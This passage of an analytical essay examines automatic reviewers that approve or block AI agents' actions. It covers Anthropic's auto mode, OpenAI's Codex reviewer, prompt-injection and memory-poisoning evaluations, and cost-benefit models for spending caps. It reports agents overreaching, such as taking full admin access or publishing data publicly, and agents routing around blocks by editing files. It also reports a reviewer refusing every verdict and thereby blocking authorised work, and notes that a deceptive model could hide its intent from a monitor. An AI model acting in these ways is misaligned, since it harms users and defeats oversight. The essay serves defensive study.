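The reviewer has more than twenty rules about what to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, sending internal data outside the organisation or turning off logging. It then looks for exceptions and for the user's authorisation, which it is supposed to read narrowly. For example, "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them, and "can we fix this?" is a question, so it does not authorise a fix. The reviewer is also supposed to judge a command by what it does rather than how it looks, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the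 reviewer has to assess the script.

After a block, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the refusal. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode goes back to asking the user, or ends the session if no user is available. If the reviewer returns no verdict, for instance because it timed out, the software blocks the action, which is Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default.

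### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer gets only two parts of the conversation, the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the results of those calls because planted instructions arrive in them. Suppose a web page contains an instruction to send a file of passwords to some address, and the agent obeys. The reviewer never reads the page, so the instruction can't influence its decision, and it can still see that the user didn't ask to send passwords anywhere. A separate scanner checks tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like prompt injection, so an attack has to get past the scanner, the agent and the reviewer.

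Anthropic also removes the agent's own explanations. Otherwise the agent could argue for a bad action, for example by saying that the user had approved it earlier.

Anthropic tested two alternatives. When the reviewer also saw the explanations and results, it did worse on real cases of overreach, perhaps because a longer text is harder to read. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

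The drawback is that the reviewer can't check what the agent has found out. If the agent cancels job `abc123` and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps with facts collected by software. The reviewer now sees the state of the code repository before judging a command that could discard uncommitted work, and the software checks whether the destination is public before the agent uploads code.

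By contrast, OpenAI's Codex reviewer also sees tool results and the agent's visible updates, and can run its own read-only checks, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. This gives the reviewer more information, but it also means an attacker's text can reach it.

Codex also sends fewer actions to review, because the agent works in a sandbox and needs approval only to go beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have prompted the user. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

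### False blocks and misses

A reviewer can block an ordinary action or miss a dangerous one, and a change that reduces one kind of error usually increases the other. In March, Anthropic measured both kinds on three sets of actions.

| | Ordinary actions blocked (10,000 cases) | Real overreaching actions missed (52 cases) | Synthetic data leaks missed (1,000 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
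| Full process | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The ordinary actions came from Anthropic employees' use of Claude Code. The overreaching ones came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. That makes them realistic, but the set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. The set is also small, with only 52 overreaching actions. If the reviewer missed nine of them, its true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

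Now apply these rates to 10,000 actions of which 10 are dangerous, as in the earlier example with human reviewers:

| | First check alone | Full process |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked | about 850 | about 40 |
| Dangerous actions missed | about 0.7 | about 1.7 |
| Share of blocks that stop something dangerous | about 1 in 90 | about 1 in 6 |

Adding the second check avoids about 810 false blocks and lets one more dangerous action through. This is worthwhile if that action would do less harm than roughly 780 false blocks. After a false block, the agent usually has to retry once. If a retry takes half a minute, 780 of them take six and a half hours. Losing six hours' work on a test copy would do about as much harm as those retries. Deleting a customer database would do far more, so an operator whose agent can reach one has reason to prefer the stricter setting.

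Too many false blocks would also bring back the prompts that auto mode is meant to replace, because the user returns to manual approval after the twentieth block. An agent doing nothing wrong would reach that point after about 235 actions on average with the first check alone, and after about 5,000 with the full process.

People with the catch rate of Anthropic's 1,053 testers would miss 8.6 of the 10 dangerous actions, but the commands in that test were different from the 52 real cases. Anthropic wrote in March that a 17% miss rate is a large improvement for someone who had turned all checks off, but arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

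### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic compared flagged sessions from May and June, drawn from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, such as deleting rows from a production database. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

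Anthropic doesn't report what share of each kind of session its safety systems flagged, and those shares could reverse the result. If the systems flagged 0.3% of manual sessions and 1% of auto mode sessions, for example, serious harm would appear in about 19 manual sessions and 24 auto mode sessions per 100,000. There is no sign that the real shares are like this, but the comparison doesn't rule it out. The comparison is therefore consistent with auto mode being safer than manual approval, but doesn't establish it.

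The evidence on usefulness has a similar weakness. Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. Some increase is expected, since the agent no longer waits for somebody to click. But developers who adopt a new mode early may have been using the agent more anyway, and the number of pull requests doesn't measure their quality.

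### 720 attempted injections

Anthropic commissioned an evaluation of prompt injection from the company Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times against each model in July. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of private data.

| Agent | With automatic review | With permission checks off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0% for each model | 0.09% on average |
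| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The models resisted nearly every attack by themselves, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent in reaching zero. If the 0.09% in the right-hand column covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. The Codex results are better evidence for automatic review itself, because there it cut successful attacks by about 70%.

The results are weaker evidence about which product is safer. Both agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, which lacked the safeguards in the companies' own browser tools. OpenAI also released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

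Even after zero successes in 720 attempts, attacks could still succeed about 0.4% of the time if all the attempts were independent. But each scenario was repeated ten times, and repeats provide less evidence than new scenarios. With only 72 independent tests, the upper limit would be about 4%. The testers also refined the attacks against an older Claude model and fixed them before the test, while real attackers can keep revising theirs. Later in August, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the researcher Rehberger reported attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode that succeeded in three or four of five runs, though he cautioned that his samples were too small to establish a general success rate.

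Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response to red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The reviewer's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that the 7% figure does not apply to ordinary use, where actions are less malicious.

Willison wrote that he would love to believe the problem is solved but wants more independent confirmation. He therefore looks for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. His approach supports withholding them even when the reviewer is good.

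### Different answers to the same question

Unlike Progent's rules, a reviewer model may give different results for the same call. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code's reviewer three times on the same 24 unauthorised actions, with the same user requests. It approved 13 the first time, 10 the second and 16 the third.

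This matters when an agent tries again. If each attempt at a dangerous action had an independent 17% chance of getting through, three attempts would have a chance of

1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%.

The attempts are not fully independent, since a reviewer that flags an action once will often flag it again. Still, there is good reason to limit repeated attempts, as both Anthropic and OpenAI do.

Both companies promise only to reduce risk. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode does not guarantee safety, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system ever to provide deterministic guarantees. An operator can add such guarantees separately with a rule that bans a tool, which applies even if the reviewer would approve the action.

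The reviewer also can't block actions that skip review. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cleaning up old files without saying exactly which. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 were edits inside the project, which auto mode lets through unreviewed. When the expected command was missing, the agent often got the same result by editing a file. Counting the unreviewed edits, auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised actions. On the 160 actions it reviewed, it still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones, and it blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

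Anthropic had reported 17% and 0.4%. Ji and colleagues point out that their results differ mostly because they wrote their requests to be unclear, while ordinary requests often aren't. But people do write unclear requests, and the 17% figure isn't a reliable estimate for those.

### Consent that nobody wrote down

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the reviewer took this as consent to overwrite the shared history of the code. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for something similar. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

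Yang and colleagues show how much of the problem comes from the user's request. They ran Ji and colleagues' 128 tasks in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, using more recent models. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved.

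The three reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the unauthorised actions and showed no clear sign of being able to tell them from authorised ones. However, 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that no reviewer could have known, because the rules appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating its limits, for example that the agent may delete only files in the development environment that belong to Alex and to the login software. The reviewers judged the same recorded actions again. The misses below are counted across all the unauthorised actions.

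| Reviewer | Unauthorised actions missed: original request | Limits stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which adjusting the reviewer's caution could not achieve. The sentence helped the agents even more. In 384 new runs with the limits stated, no agent proposed an unauthorised action, and the share of tasks that Claude Code finished correctly rose from 25% to 94%. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) also reports that removing the statement of what the user consented to raised Claude Code's rate of overreach from 0.0% to 17.1%.

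A user probably won't do as well, because the researchers took their sentences from the answer key, which made the sentences complete and correct, and nobody tested partial or mistaken ones. If a user can state the limits this exactly, ordinary software could enforce many of them as argument rules, without a model's judgment. The reviewer is then most useful for limits that are hard to write as rules.

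Using a stronger model as the reviewer did not solve the problem, although Trębacz and colleagues had found that more powerful models were better at recognising both risk and the user's intentions. When Yang and colleagues replaced Codex's reviewer with a stronger OpenAI model, it missed 82 of 84 unauthorised actions, compared with 77 before. Even a stronger model can't work out a rule that nobody stated. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 seemed to do much better, missing one of 24 unauthorised actions. But this was only because it refused to give a reasoned verdict in all 197 cases that reached the second check, and the software treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

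The study also measures the effect of hiding tool results from reviewers. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the result of an earlier search. In a common test procedure, reviewers who were told the limits missed 60% of unauthorised cancellations when the results were hidden, compared with 4% when they were included. The reviewers' input contained no planted instructions, so this doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to hide the results. It does suggest that software should look up a few trusted facts, such as who owns a job, and pass them to the reviewer.

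A reviewer may approve an action even when it detects that consent is missing. Codex's reviewer rates authorisation and risk separately. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 unauthorised actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, then approved 16 of them. It usually cited the small or reversible effect of the action, which a user may not accept as a good reason if a colleague has lost files.

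### Faults in common

The reviewer will catch many of the agent's errors if the two make mistakes independently, but it adds little when they share a misunderstanding. In Yang and colleagues' tests, each product used an agent and a reviewer from the same company, and in Qwen Code they were the same model. An agent and a reviewer trained on similar material could well both interpret "clean up" too broadly.

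Giving the agent and the reviewer different jobs helps to some extent. Trębacz and colleagues point out that developers train the main agent to finish the task, which pushes it to treat a refusal as another obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer also prevents the agent's bad reasoning from spreading to the reviewer.

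It is hard to say how much error an agent and its reviewer still share. Qwen Code's reviewer, which is the same model as its agent, missed a smaller share of unauthorised actions than Codex's, but the agents had proposed different actions, so the comparison is not fair. When nine models judged identical actions in the common procedure, their miss rates with the original requests ranged from 29% to 87%. Models clearly differ in judgment, and an operator might gain from a reviewer made by another company. A fair test would pair one agent with several reviewers and count the errors that each pair shares.

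Trębacz and colleagues say that their reviewer does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews its actions.

### Where Anthropic still wants a person

The error rates support Anthropic's advice that people review high-stakes production changes themselves. An automatic reviewer that misses one dangerous action in six is very helpful for checking thousands of small, mostly reversible actions, but it is not enough on its own to protect a database that a company can't restore.

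Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* similarly tells users to switch to manual approval when mistakes would be hard to undo, "like sending messages or making purchases". The email agent and the shopping agent do these things. The guide also says that if the user has set a connected tool to "Always allow", auto mode doesn't review its calls unless the connector marks the tool as destructive. Someone who chose that setting for `send_email` to avoid the prompts may have no check on any later message.

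Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists browser purchases among the actions that Claude may not take in any mode, rather than leaving them to the reviewer or the user's approval. Claude can fill the basket, but the user has to pay.

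## Weighing lost usefulness against prevented harm

Anthropic's ban on browser purchases protects Claude's users from some bad purchases, but it also makes them pay for all the good ones by hand. An operator can compare the two effects by putting them in the same unit, such as dollars a month:

net value of a control = useful work it preserves − expected harm it lets through − attention and upkeep it costs.

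Expected harm is the number of harmful attempts a month, times the loss from each, times the share that get past the control. Upkeep includes adding new suppliers to a list of approved recipients.

Two recent models weigh usefulness against harm in similar ways. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) adds the cost of referring decisions to a person to a penalty for each error the agent makes alone. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), an agent has one of five levels of tool authority, from 0 to 4. Each higher level allows more tasks, but the risk of an incident grows with the square of the level, so the step from 3 to 4 adds seven times as much risk as the step from 0 to 1.

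### The shopping agent in figures

All the figures in this example are invented, except the catch rates, which come from Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers. The agent makes 100 purchases a month, each worth $5 to the user if the agent pays and $2 if the user has to pay by hand. A harmful attempt happens once every two months on average and would cost $800 if it succeeded. Each confirmation takes 50 cents' worth of the user's attention, and upkeep is free.

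| Control | Useful work | Expected harm | Attention | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 | $400 | $0 | $100 |
| Payment withheld | $200 | $0 | $0 | $200 |
| Every purchase confirmed, 13.6% of harmful ones caught | $500 | $346 | $50 | $104 |
| Hard $60 cap | $470 | $30 | $0 | $440 |
| $60 cap with user override, 17% caught | $500 | $332 | $5 | $163 |

Withholding payment is better than having no control, but the hard cap is worth more than twice as much as withholding. Under the cap, the user pays for ten large purchases a month by hand, and the agent makes the other 90. A harmful attempt can still take $60, so the expected harm is 0.5 × $60 = $30.

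Having the user confirm every purchase is hardly better than doing nothing. The expected harm is $4 per purchase, and a user who prevents 13.6% of it saves 54 cents but uses 50 cents' worth of attention.

The override lets the user approve a purchase above the cap instead of paying by hand. This recovers $30 of useful work, but it also gives an $800 theft a way through. If *c* is the share of harmful attempts that the user catches, the override beats the hard cap only when

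$495 − $400 × (1 − *c*) > $440,

which requires *c* to be above about 86%. This assumes that every harmful attempt exceeds the cap, and that a user who catches one stops the agent before it spends anything. People who see only ten requests a month may well catch more than 17%. But even at the 76% that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers reached with the best prompt, the override would be worth about $398.

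The hard cap's result also assumes only one purchase per attack. With *n* purchases of $60, the net value falls to $470 − $30*n*. Without a cap on total spending, nine purchases per attack are enough to make the hard cap no better than withholding payment.

The dollar cost of a person's attention also varies more than the example suggests. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats this attention as a resource that several agents share. Each answer delays the other tasks waiting for that person, so a question should cost more when the person is busy. A confirmation that costs 50 cents on a quiet evening might cost several dollars during a working day.

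### When nobody knows the probabilities

A real user doesn't know how often harmful attempts will happen. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, has a formula for how many of an agent's actions to leave unreviewed, and acknowledges that nobody has estimated its parameters. If *a* is the unreviewed share, the expected cost per action is

*T*(*a*) = *r*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*),

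where *r* is the cost of a review, *h* is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and *β* measures how far errors spread through later unreviewed actions. With *β* = 1.5, the best choice is to leave 78% of actions unreviewed if *h* is about 30% of *r*, but only 8% if *h* is 80% of *r*.

The formula treats every reviewed action as harmless, so it ignores the harm that review misses. In the shopping example, *h* is $4 and *r* is 50 cents, so the formula favours reviewing everything. But with a catch rate of 13.6%, reviewing everything gains the user only $4 a month.

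The best control can be clear even when the rate of harmful attempts is uncertain. With the other figures unchanged, the hard cap is the best of the five controls if they happen anywhere from about once every two years to four or five times a month. If attempts are rarer, having no control is better, but by at most $30 a month. The cap's value also doesn't depend on the $800 figure, because an attempt to steal $8,000 would still take only $60.

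The textbook also applies a result from Gordon and Loeb, who found in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best level of security spending never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. Here that limit is $147 a month. Withholding the payment tool gives up $300 of useful work, about twice the limit, yet still beats having no control. Gordon and Loeb assume that the last part of a risk is the most expensive to remove, whereas withholding removes the whole risk at once. The limit is therefore more useful for deciding how much to spend on reviewers and monitoring than for deciding whether to withhold a tool.

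### The leaked inbox

Now suppose the email agent writes 100 replies a month, each worth $5 if the agent sends it and $2 if the user has to send it. An attacker tries to steal a password-reset code once every 40 months on average. This case has no equivalent of a $60 cap.

Withholding `send_email` gives up $300 of useful work a month. It is therefore the better choice when

share of leaks missed × leaks attempted per month × loss per leak > $300,

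assuming that the alternative costs nothing in attention or usefulness and that the user checks the drafts.

| Loss per leak | Expected harm per month with no control | Share of leaks a control can miss before withholding is better |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $500 | 60% |
| $200,000 | $5,000 | 6% |
| $2 million | $50,000 | 0.6% |

A reviewer model that misses 17% of leaks would be accurate enough for the first inbox but not for the other two. A control has to be more accurate when the possible loss is larger, and a few hundred tests are too few to demonstrate a miss rate of 0.6%.

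Letting the agent send replies to approved recipients and only draft the rest sacrifices much less usefulness. If 80 of the 100 replies go to approved recipients, this preserves $440 of useful work.

The shopping and email examples differ partly because money is divisible, so a spending cap can reduce an $800 theft to $60. Operators can limit the size of some leaks too. A customer-service agent that can open only 20 customer records a day can't leak 50,000 in one night. A limit like this does little to protect a single password or an unpublished merger plan.

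Reversibility also reduces the loss. If the user has a 75% chance of getting a full refund for any harmful purchase, the expected harm with no control falls from $400 to $100. Having no control is then worth $400 a month, twice as much as withholding payment. Anthropic likewise treated reversible harm as less severe when it graded real sessions, scoring an overwritten scratch file 0 and a leak of a company's entire source code 10. A refund or a backup helps only if someone notices the damage, and Salerno and colleagues found that users also care whether they can work out afterwards what an agent did.

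### How much each extra check adds

In his November audit study, Shavit replayed recorded AgentDojo runs under increasingly strict checks. He started with a list of allowed tools, then added limits on arguments, and then added rules on the order of calls. The figures below are for the version that lets the agent look up the user's own data freely.

The last column uses the invented values from the shopping example ($3 for a blocked task and 50 cents for a review) and an assumed attack rate of one task in 1,000.

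| Checks | Attacks reaching the harmful step | Ordinary tasks blocked | Ordinary tasks only sent for review | Cost per additional attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Tool list | 9.6% | 8.8% | 0% | about $730 |
| Tool list and argument limits | 4.3% | 8.8% | 16.6% | about $1,600 |
| Full audit, including order | 2.0% | 23.2% | 8.4% | about $17,000 |

On these values, the tool list is worth having if an attack costs more than about $730, so it would barely pay for itself against an $800 theft. Argument limits would pay for themselves against a $20,000 leak but not against the theft. The order rules stop a few more attacks but block many more tasks, and Shavit also found that they gave the least protection for the usefulness lost.

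Argument limits stop this many attacks only if the reviewer refuses every harmful call. Shavit tested a reasoning model as the reviewer, showing it the plan and earlier calls but no tool results. The model refused all 226 harmful calls but approved only seven of the 28 ordinary ones, and a tired person might do much worse.

Shavit cautions that replaying recorded runs can overstate safety, because a live agent might find another way to do harm after a block. Replaying can also understate usefulness, because it counts a blocked task as failed even though a live agent might still complete it. He therefore doesn't claim that his audit beats AgentDojo's own tool filter, which researchers tested with live agents.

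### What the benchmarks miss

Some AgentDojo tasks and scores are faulty. In some cases, the planted text overwrites the bill the agent is supposed to pay, so no agent could complete the task. In another, the agent passes only if a colleague's inbox contains exactly one new message, so an agent that sends the right summary and then a second message fails. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues fixed such problems, GPT-4o's utility under attack without a defence rose from 60.9% to 72.2%.

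Agent Security Bench has a more serious fault. It adds the attacker's tools to the set the agent has chosen, then counts any use of them as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, attack success fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. The large reductions that Progent and ToolFence achieved on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence about real attacks.

**Most tasks are too predictable.** *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it finds. It introduces 60 longer tasks that all require this, such as a purchase during which the shop emails a login code. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, so a defence can't succeed by ignoring every instruction the agent reads.

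| GPT-4o on AgentDyn | Benign utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

The filter removed tools that seemed irrelevant at the start, and CaMeL could not depart from its original program. Progent did better with Gemini 2.5 Pro but completed only 25.0% of tasks, compared with 51.7% for the undefended agent. The researchers told the agents not to ask for confirmation, so the results don't show how many more tasks they could have completed with a user's help. Still, the earlier estimate that the tool filter loses about eight points is far too low for open-ended work. An agent that shops across several sites probably needs a fixed spending cap more than a list of tools chosen in advance.

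Real attackers adapt to defences. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having a model rewrite each planted instruction over six rounds, using only the number of successes as feedback. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, attack success against the text filter PIGuard rose from 0% to 28.0%. Against Progent, which limits actions instead of trying to recognise attacks, it reached 7.7%.

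Vague requests were the riskiest. With no defence, AgentDojo's original attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside content, as in "do what the plumber's email asks", compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more specific kinds of request. Progent kept attack success at or below 11% for all three, but on many of the vague tasks it allowed only read-only tools, so the agent would be unable to do what the plumber asked.

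**An attack can outlast its session.** Agents increasingly keep notes between tasks, and an attacker can plant an instruction in them. *Bad Memory* (2026) points out that AgentDojo has no method for testing this. *MemHarmBench* (2026) uses two sessions. The agent reads the attacker's text in the first and gets an ordinary task without that text in the second, so any harm must come through its memory. One successful injection could then cause many harmful attempts, and starting a new conversation for each task would not help if the agent keeps its notes. A cumulative spending cap would still limit the loss.

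Finally, an attack success rate doesn't measure how often attacks happen, so the number of harmful attempts a month must come from another source. Most of these benchmarks test only attacks, but *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks in which an agent causes harm without an attacker, because the request is ambiguous or the stakes are high.

### Do stronger models need fewer limits?

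There is a good case that better models make limits unnecessary. Recent Claude models resisted all 720 injection attempts in one test, and a limit that prevents no harm only makes an agent less useful. If a better model cut the shopping agent's harmful attempts by 99%, having no control would be worth $496 a month, compared with about $470 for the hard cap and still only $200 for withholding the payment tool.

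But better models are also better attackers, so a model's resistance depends on which model is attacking it. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) describes an attacker made of 16 cooperating agents that share notes and can make up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. When weaker Gemini models ran the attacker, Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack for the first 150 attempts. When Argon ran the attacker, the defending Argon resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 attempts and in 66% after all 320.

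The test differs from real use in ways that could affect the results. The attacker's goals were mostly harmless, such as logging made-up blood-pressure readings after booking a tutoring session, and a model might be more wary of attempted theft. Google also turned off the protections it normally runs outside the model. But a real attacker can practise on their own copy of an agent before attacking anyone else's.

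An agent that resists prompt injection can still overreach or make mistakes. Anthropic describes two incidents that involved no attacker. In one, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the other, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked both actions. People also give better agents larger budgets and access to more accounts, which increases the possible loss. If a model makes a tenth as many serious errors but its user gives it ten times as much money to spend, the expected harm stays the same.

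Better models therefore mainly weaken the case for limits that greatly reduce usefulness, such as withholding payment or confirming every purchase. Users can also loosen the limits that reduce usefulness only slightly, without removing them. If harmful attempts fall by 99%, the user could raise the hard cap to $300 and have to pay for only one purchase a month by hand. This would be worth $495.50, 50 cents less than having no cap, and would still rule out a single $800 loss.

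### Recommended combinations

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends controls at several levels in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). Developers train the model to give untrusted text less authority than the user's instructions. Fixed limits outside the model, such as a sandbox and network restrictions, control what it can reach. Classifiers look for attacks that those limits would allow. The software that runs the agent logs and checks its actions, and the operator tests unfamiliar tools in a sandbox before giving them real data.

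The Forum advises against relying on detection alone, which fits the AutoDojo results. It recommends asking people to confirm high-stakes or irreversible actions, but warns that this may create only an illusion of oversight if they click through the prompts. It also acknowledges that narrower powers can make an agent less useful, and leaves operators to weigh that loss against the harm prevented.

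Under Microsoft's July guidance for organisations, each agent gets its own identity, a named human owner and a list of approved tools. Reading and writing use separate roles, and the agent gets extra permissions only for the workflow that needs them. High-impact actions, such as deleting or exporting data, need further approval. Each connected service rechecks the agent's permissions on every call instead of relying on another service's check.

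The guidance also addresses how limits weaken over time. A team may give an agent a broad reading role, later ask it to fix the problems it finds, and grant more access than it needs because that is quicker than designing a new role. Microsoft therefore recommends regularly reviewing an agent's combined permissions, since roles that are reasonable individually can be dangerous in combination. It also advises teams to practise disabling the agent and reversing its actions before an incident, which makes more harm reversible without removing any of the agent's tools.

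Neither document measures how much harm its combination prevents or how much usefulness is lost. The Forum's list of open problems also includes how to grant permissions only when a task needs them and revoke them right afterwards. Temporary permissions work for a single purchase, but an agent that updates the user's calendar from their inbox every morning would have to request the same permissions every day.
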